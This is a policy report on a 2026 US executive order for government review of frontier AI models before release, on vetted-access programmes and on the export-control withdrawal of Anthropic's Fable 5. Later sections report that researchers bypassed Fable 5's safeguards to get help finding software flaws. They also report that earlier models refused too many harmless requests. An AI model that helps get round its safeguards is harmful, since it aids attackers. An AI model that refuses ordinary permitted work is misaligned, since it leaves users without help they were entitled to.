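Under its closing provision, section 3 does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This matters most to a developer that gets an unwelcome ruling, because no agency can use section 3 to hold back its model. Critics such as the Center for American Progress still call the arrangement voluntary in name only.

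### When the 30 days run

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government itself is the first trusted partner. News reports have often wrongly said that the period ends at public release, including Fortune (2026), which described a review lasting "up to a month before their public release", and JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

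Suppose a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 15 March. Under the order, the government could have access from 30 January, 44 days before the public. If the period ended at public release instead, the government's access would start on 13 February, only 16 days before the partners got the model.

The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partner stage, so the whole process can take much longer than 30 days. It also may not delay the release if the government's access overlaps with testing the developer would have done anyway.

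In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI governance consultant De Mooy (2026) objects that the order does not specify when the review period starts, what would justify extending it or what happens when it ends. De Mooy proposes that the developer should be free to release the model when the period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons. Section 3 already leaves the developer legally free to release the model at that point. De Mooy's rule would add a public commitment, making it harder for officials to extend the review through informal pressure.

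### The draft that Trump abandoned

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He said he disliked parts of the order and thought it "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, names Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks among those who opposed it. OpenAI reportedly supported it.

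The draft asked developers to submit certain models at least 90 days before release. CyberScoop reported that "release" meant public release. Submission was voluntary, as in the signed order, and the draft also gave operators of critical infrastructure early access.

The government's period changed from a minimum ("at least 90 days") to a maximum ("up to 30 days"), so a developer can follow the signed order by giving the government a week. The signed order is stricter in one respect, because the government's period now ends before the partners' begins.

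The draft also had the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, design the framework, according to The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*. The signed order gave that job to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which had to consult Cairncross among other officials. Trump signed the order without a ceremony. The White House said in a social media post that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", Fortune reported.

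### Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse

Early access to a hacking model protects people only if someone uses that time to fix the flaws the model finds. Section 2 of the order therefore told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days late.

The clearinghouse keeps companies and agencies from interfering with each other when they scan the same software. It also checks that reported flaws are real, helps decide which to fix first, and coordinates the distribution of patches. This is most useful for open-source code, which thousands of products may contain without their owners knowing. *美國啟動AI資安情資共享平台Gold Eagle* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the example of Log4j, a free software library with a flaw that became public in 2021. Fixing it took a large joint effort by CISA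 and private companies. The report also says that the Treasury manages Gold Eagle and that it had already begun to collect reports of flaws.

Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that the administration had not specified who would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. The lack of detail on data protection is serious because a list of unpatched flaws in essential software would be very valuable to an attacker. Experts told Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that the government had promised too much, although they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

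Companies that report flaws also take a legal risk. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank's reports could expose it to regulators or lawsuits. The law firm Ropes & Gray raises a similar concern about subpoenas. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect companies from liability, but the firm advises them to check that the law covers what they share.

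### What the government has kept secret

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the agencies finished it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the completed framework with staff from a larger group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions who said the administration did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to companies taking part in the process.

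Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework publicly "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Five Democratic senators had written to the administration on 3 August to ask for a public framework. They also asked whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

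Most of what has become public since then came through a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The first response, in mid-September, was 132 pages long. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement that month. The government still declined to produce the documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

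The refusal, dated 30 October, came with an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index, which is all that officials have disclosed in writing about the framework. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages sent to AI labs between 25 June and 17 September, identifying trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government was therefore approving partners five weeks before it finalized the framework. The last record is a draft executive order dated 24 May, which the government cites as its record on the legal authority for both the framework and Gold Eagle. The index lists no terms for taking part in Gold Eagle.

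The table separates what is public from what is not.

| Question | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Who has read the framework? | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies attended the August meeting, according to Forlini | Whether any allied government has read it |
| Who takes part? | Some AI labs have received lists of cleared partners | Which labs, and on what terms |
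| What do the agencies test? | Hacking ability, reportedly only in models whose weights stay private | The tasks, the threshold and the models that have reached it |
| How long does it take? | Up to 30 days before release to partners | When the period starts and whether officials can extend it |
| What follows a bad result? | The order provides for no consequence | Whether the framework does, and whether a developer can appeal |

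Campus Technology, again citing Politico, reports that the White House also agreed to the companies' request to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. The reports do not specify whether the exception covers tests on the public. If it does, some users could be trying a version of a model before government testers have examined it.

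The review's most important limit, shown in the last row of the table, is that Section 3 gives officials no power to act on an alarming result. They would have to persuade the developer to strengthen its safeguards, wait longer or accept a shorter list of partners. If it refused, they would need a different power, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June.

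The government has also changed its explanation for the secrecy. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and when Axios asked in August why the framework was not public, an official answered, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". By the end of October, the government was withholding the framework partly under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers classified material, and warning of "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the framework after August, or the first official may have spoken imprecisely. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the withholding.

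### Taking part or declining

A developer that takes part learns early whether its model is covered and gets a say in which organisations use the model first. It can also tell customers that the model has been through a government security review, which De Mooy identifies as an incentive. Perhaps the greatest benefit is that officials who have already examined a model are less likely to be alarmed by it after release.

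The main drawbacks for developers are the time the review takes and the exposure of their product. For up to 30 days, government staff can study a model that competitors would want to see. Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine the confidentiality and intellectual property terms before they agree. The developer also has to accept a verdict it may be unable to check. The firm notes that a foreign company's own government may object to it giving an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

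A developer that declines the review breaks no law and faces no penalty under the order. But the government also buys AI, funds research and controls exports, and Campus Technology points out that developers might have little commercial choice but to participate if agencies came to expect it of their suppliers. Ropes & Gray expects informal pressure on companies that decline while their competitors take part.

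A large American developer that sells to the government is probably better off taking part. It already has secure facilities and staff who deal with officials, and it has watched Anthropic lose access to its own market for nearly three weeks. A smaller company has a harder decision, since it has less to lose in federal contracts but also fewer people to manage a classified review. It may not know there is a decision to make, because the government has shown the framework only to companies it invited.

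### Whether the NSA should judge by its own standard

The memo *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) offers the most detailed criticism of the review's design. The NSA helps write the benchmark, and its director then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The director might designate a harmless model and delay it unnecessarily, or miss a dangerous one. The memo adds that developers have less reason to volunteer when they cannot tell whether the agencies treat every company alike.

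It is not unusual for an agency to both set and apply a standard, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. But as an article in Tech Policy Press points out, drug approval involves published criteria, public comment and records that courts and outside experts can eventually examine. The review under Executive Order 14409 has none of these, so the lack of any outside check is a stronger reason to criticize it than the NSA's double role.

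Publishing a test could help attackers or let developers train models to fail it. That is a good reason to keep the tasks and scores secret, but not the procedure. De Mooy cites the precedent of American export rules, which have for decades published the technical limits above which a product needs a licence, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. The agencies could publish the kinds of ability that bring a model under review, the time limits, the possible outcomes and the route of appeal without revealing any test questions.

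The NSA also has its own interest in these models, since it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. A few weeks of early access to the world's best hacking model would be useful for those break-ins. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model during the review, but the framework is secret, so outsiders cannot know whether those limits forbid using the model to hack foreign networks.

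As a remedy, Liu proposes putting a separate assessor between the developer and the NSA. The memo recommends federally funded research and development centres, non-profit institutions that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The agencies would still write the benchmark. The developer would give its model directly to one of the centres, which would test it in an isolated facility, keep complete logs and report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA director would still make the final decision, but with a written record from outside the NSA.

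The Federation of American Scientists put the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, initially for about 15 to 30 evaluations a year. Even the lower first-year figure is three times CAISI's annual budget. In its memo, the federation rejected giving the job to CAISI, partly because the center has too few staff to test that many models within 30 days.

This would be an improvement, especially because a recorded "undetermined" would make it harder to present a doubtful measurement as a firm one. According to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and results often carry unreported uncertainty. But the four centres named in the proposal depend on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be independent of developers but much less so of the agency whose judgement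 they were checking. The memo itself describes them as "not perfectly insulated". Even an assessor who applies the benchmark properly cannot fix a threshold set in the wrong place. A congressional committee with security clearances, or a second agency with the right to dissent in writing, would be better placed to question the threshold.

### How the government chooses trusted partners

The other main criticism concerns who gets a covered model first. Early access lets a company find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers can look for them, and may give it a commercial advantage. The order gives only a general purpose for choosing partners, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. By early August, roughly 100 organisations had access to models under the informal process that preceded the framework, and De Mooy found no published criteria for choosing those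 organisations.

Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, broadly welcomed the order. But he warned in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that the government could use its discretion to choose partners and decide which models are covered against companies in conflict with the administration. Allen makes the same argument more sharply, citing earlier retaliation against AI companies that limited how the government could use their technology.

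The government defends this secrecy on commercial grounds. According to the October index, officials draw the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that the labs submit to the National Cyber Director's office. A lab can reasonably want to keep its customers' names from competitors, and thieves might also use a public list to find an unreleased model. Neither argument applies to the criteria, which the government could publish without naming any partner, just as it can publish the qualifications for a security clearance without naming the people who hold one.

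If the candidates come from customer lists, an organisation that buys nothing from a leading lab has little chance of being considered. Section 2 of the order tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations are the least likely to be large customers of an AI lab. They may have another route, but the index does not mention one.

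The Federation of American Scientists' memo, published three weeks before the index, proposed a rule that would address this directly. NIST would publish criteria after public comment, and a commercial relationship with the developer could not be the basis for choosing a partner. A candidate would have to show that it does important work in critical infrastructure, can keep the model secure and will log its use. Its commercial gain would also have to be proportionate to the public benefit. The estimated cost is $2.5 million at first, then less than $1 million a year.

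The memo cites CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative as evidence. This industry partnership began in 2021 without clear membership rules. Its first members were mostly large technology and security companies, and CISA's own advisory committee later told the agency to clarify the requirements. Liu wanted NIST to publish the new criteria before the government chose its first partners. The government has already chosen them, but criteria could still govern the next round. The memo also recommends regular reassessment, which would let officials apply the criteria to the partners they have approved.

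## Releasing a model to chosen users first

AI companies were choosing early users for their most capable models before the federal review existed, and they still run most of the early-access programmes. The main reason is to give defenders time. If a model is good at finding software flaws, a company that maintains a browser or an operating system can use a few months' lead to repair flaws that attackers would otherwise find. This lead is temporary, and in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It warned that these developers could release them without safeguards against misuse.

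The other reason to limit a release is that safeguards often can't separate legitimate requests from malicious ones. A request to find a vulnerability in a program looks much the same from an engineer as from an attacker, so a filter that blocks one tends to block both. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for the general release of a model with such strong hacking ability. Releasing the model to a small group of known users lets them use it while the developer improves the filters.

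### How developers control access

The simplest control is a list of approved organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic now also vary a model's safeguards by customer. OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak, and its help page describes three levels of access.

| Level | Who can have it | Safeguards | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Full | Reviewing and patching code |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, but full safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 | Analysing malware, sorting reported flaws, responding to break-ins |
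| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, including Astra, and access to specialised hacking models | Authorised break-in tests, writing working attacks to confirm a flaw |

An individual who applies for Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and can no longer sign in with a password. The reduced safeguards take effect only when an approved user switches them on. Users may test only systems they own or have permission to test. Access to the most capable specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval in addition to Red.

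OpenAI also watches what users do. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes automatic filters that check an answer as the model writes it. If a filter detects possible misuse in a higher-risk case, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the whole account, which helps when a single request is ambiguous. For example, a month of questions about other people's servers is stronger evidence of misuse than one question about a flaw in a web server.

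On 6 October, Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), explains that the higher tiers block less but have stricter identity and security checks. Individual researchers can apply for the Defense tier, but only organisations can get Red Team Access. According to claudenews's *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (2026), participants generally have to let Anthropic retain data to look for misuse, although some customers can still use certain models without retention. Retention is a risk for security teams because their records may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

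A developer can release the same underlying model as both a public product and a restricted one. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 this way. Fable declines high-risk hacking and biology requests or passes them to a different Claude model, while Mythos answers more of them for vetted users.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which launched the partner programme of that name, presents this as the company's own decision and mentions only "ongoing discussions" with American officials. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It had also found a flaw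 that automated testing tools had missed in five million passes.

Anthropic chose twelve launch partners, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own and open-source software and to test their defences. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

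On 2 June Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic said a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the organisations. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those with access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

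The government became more involved with the next model, Mythos 5. After the June export order, Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval, according to a notice listed on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. The Korean summary says that the successor, Mythos 5.1, was also open only to some verified American organisations until the October reorganisation. The programme had spread across more than 15 countries by June, but access to its newer models was largely limited to American organisations.

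### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the National Cyber Director's staff and the science and technology policy office at the White House asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

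OpenAI's own results partly support the comparison with Mythos. On the ExploitBench hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But OpenAI found that the model stayed below the "critical" level in its safety framework. In tests on two browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI said it chose a phased release partly because such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model.

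The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies. OpenAI said in its announcement that their participation "has been shared with the government", which sounds as if it merely notified officials. But Altman had earlier told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also describes government approval of each customer, and adds that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected such severe limits. It is most likely that OpenAI proposed the companies and that officials could turn them down.

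OpenAI agreed to the arrangement but objected to it in the same announcement. The company said it did not want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It called the preview a short-term step towards wide availability while it and the government worked out a repeatable process under the executive order.

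CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI permission to proceed, and the public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed that account in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide the timing and scope of their releases. That is what the executive order says, but it does not explain why officials were approving individual customers.

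### Releases since August

OpenAI imposed the next delay itself, holding back GPT-6 Astra in early August because it could not rule out that the model had a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that on 10 August the company gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of the older model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. The model had built a complete attack on a well-protected browser. When the browser opened a file, the attack ran commands on the host computer.

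OpenAI decided to release Astra widely anyway because it judged the new safeguards sufficient. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring provide further protection when the model fails to refuse, but a determined attacker can try many times.

A small group of "alpha testers" got access to Astra's full hacking ability first. According to Fortune (2026), they included the US government, but OpenAI would not name the organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the general release began on 3 September with organisations in Daybreak, and that paying customers were to follow "in the coming days". TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the wait annoyed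 users and that Altman apologised for it.

OpenAI had said that Blue customers would get Astra for advanced defensive work after the testers did. According to its help page, which OpenAI has since updated to cover GPT-6.2, Blue customers still have the standard safeguards on Astra, and the company is working on extending that access to them. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also have reduced refusals only for Red customers.

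Anthropic moved towards looser filters in the same week, releasing Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September and Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the new safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions. Customers had complained that the earlier versions refused too many requests. Google also has a vetted-access programme for a model called Flash Cyber, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

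| Model | Chosen users | Who chose them | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations from April, about 200 from June | Anthropic | None |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies from 26 June | OpenAI, with government approval | 9 July |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted organisations from 1 September, at first only American ones | Anthropic | Same day, as Fable 5.1 with stricter safeguards |
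| GPT-6 Astra | Alpha testers, then Daybreak organisations from 3 September | OpenAI | September, with standard safeguards |

It is much harder to tell which of these later models the government reviewed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes the company's own tests and safeguards and does not mention a federal review. But the index of records the government withheld in October lists messages to AI labs about cleared partners up to 17 September, two weeks after Astra's launch. The index does not identify the models, so it does not show whether Astra was one of them.

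Developers may also not be disclosing government reviews that did take place. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release. He also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but does not name them. Some could be the Anthropic models whose withdrawal is already public. If his account is right, a developer's silence about government review is poor evidence that GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 was released without it.

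### Defenders and favoured firms

A limited release does the most good when the chosen users maintain software that many others run. When the developers of OpenBSD fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including organisations that will never have access to Mythos. By the start of June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. By October, the count of verified findings had reached 129,000, according to claudenews. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of flaw, and claudenews notes that verified flaws have not necessarily been fixed.

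Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and patching flaws now hold defenders back more than finding them does. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. CyberScoop also reports that Claude Security, which is built on a publicly available model, had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Giving many organisations a good model may therefore help more with repairs than giving a few organisations the best one.

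The programmes have been small compared with the need. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview in June, which is one in a thousand even if only 200,000 need such tools. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to reach defenders who have little money. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a $35 million fund of usage credits that Anthropic set up in August for groups that help secure open-source software. In *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, OpenAI says that after attacks on American water systems it offered states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help.

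Firms chosen for early access can use a model that their excluded competitors cannot. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. Three security companies, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, appear both on Anthropic's April list and among the 16 partners named in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

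OpenAI's rules can give its approved partners a commercial advantage over other security firms. Ordinary Daybreak customers may not use the programme to serve their own clients, but approved partners may build it into the products and services they sell. The advantage continues after a public launch because the public version keeps the filters that interfere with security work. Fortune reports that OpenAI itself regards sales for defensive security as a critical source of revenue.

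Anthropic's decision in April still looks justified. Its model was well ahead of the public ones, and it gave organisations whose repairs protect many others months to use it. The GPT-5.6 preview did much less for defenders, since around 20 companies could not repair much in 13 days. The better argument for the preview is that it gave CAISI time to test the model. In both cases, keeping many of the users secret is hard to defend, because outsiders cannot check whether a firm got access because its software is important or because it is a valuable customer.

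### The NSA's reported request on cryptography

In December a dispute emerged over research that no release plan would have covered. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a summary by Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reports a request from the administration, and says that Google had made similar findings to a lesser extent and that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

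In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. The statement does not confirm the request or announce a pause, and it agrees with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

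Restricting a model's release cannot contain a discovery of this kind. Someone who steals the mathematics can use it without the model. Defending against it means replacing encryption across the internet, which takes far longer than patching a program. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to need several years to move their own systems to the new standards, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. This is a serious argument for keeping the details secret but a weaker one for stopping the research, because defenders need to know which systems to replace first.

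In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication put nobody at immediate risk. The December findings, however, concern cryptography that people already rely on. If the reported arrangement took effect, the NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, would learn of new weaknesses before almost anyone who needs to fix them.

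## When the government orders a released model withdrawn

Before releasing a model, a developer can resolve officials' concerns while no customers depend on it. Once the model is on sale, the government needs legal authority to remove it, which Executive Order 14409 does not provide. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law, and Anthropic had to switch off two models worldwide three days after releasing them. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had used export controls to pull a commercial AI product, as opposed to hardware, off the market.

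### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, and a small number of security partners received Mythos 5, which had fewer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to help find software flaws. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it has reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

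David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein (2026) reports this as the government's version in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Anthropic does not mention such a request in either of its two public accounts of the episode.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. He barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, adds that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Export lawyers call this an is-informed letter, which BIS, the Commerce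 Department's export control bureau, uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for exports that did not previously require one. The requirement takes effect immediately, and the government does not normally publish the letter.

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it included those inside the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an address shows only roughly where a user is, not their citizenship. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

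### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic complied with the order and publicly disputed it the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. At that point the government had given the company only verbal evidence.

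Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If those results are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing they could not already get from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so Amazon and the government could repeat the comparison.

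Relief came in two stages.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On sale to the public | Open to a small number of partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Allowed for organisations on a government list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn |
| 1 July | Back for users worldwide, with a new filter | Back for a set of US organisations |

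The 26 June letter listed the permitted organisations in an annex. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported the letter and described the talks behind it as intense and daily.

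Four days later Lutnick announced that BIS had withdrawn the controls on both models after evaluating their "diversion risks", the chance that they would end up in the wrong hands. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

The government still had influence after it lifted the controls. After 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give foreign users access to Mythos 5, but it was still coordinating with officials over which domestic and international partners could have it.

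### What Anthropic undertook

Anthropic's one immediate change to Fable 5 was a new filter, trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the filter stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. That finding is awkward for the government because the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick sent the letter.

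The company also published four commitments:

- It will give government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic engineers will work alongside the testers.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports with them before publication, and join the federal clearinghouse for software flaws.
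- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide a significant amount of computing power for it.
- It will work with the government and rivals on a shared, voluntary standard for testing and security.

Anthropic concedes that these commitments combine new proposals with work it was already doing. The published text gives no deadlines, minimum testing periods or amounts of computing power, so an outsider would struggle to prove a breach. For officials, sending another letter would be simpler than proving one.

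The episode also showed that developers and governments have no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is, so nobody can say in advance which findings justify taking a model down. Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would score low on the first. Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to help draft the scale. The scale would be more useful if the government adopted it too, since officials decide when to act.

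### What counts as an export

Lutnick drew his authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS administers the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products with military uses. The regulations apply to physical goods, software and "technology", which the act defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item.

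An export ordinarily means sending or taking a controlled item out of the country. If someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person, the regulations also treat that release as a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both kinds of export in the June letter.

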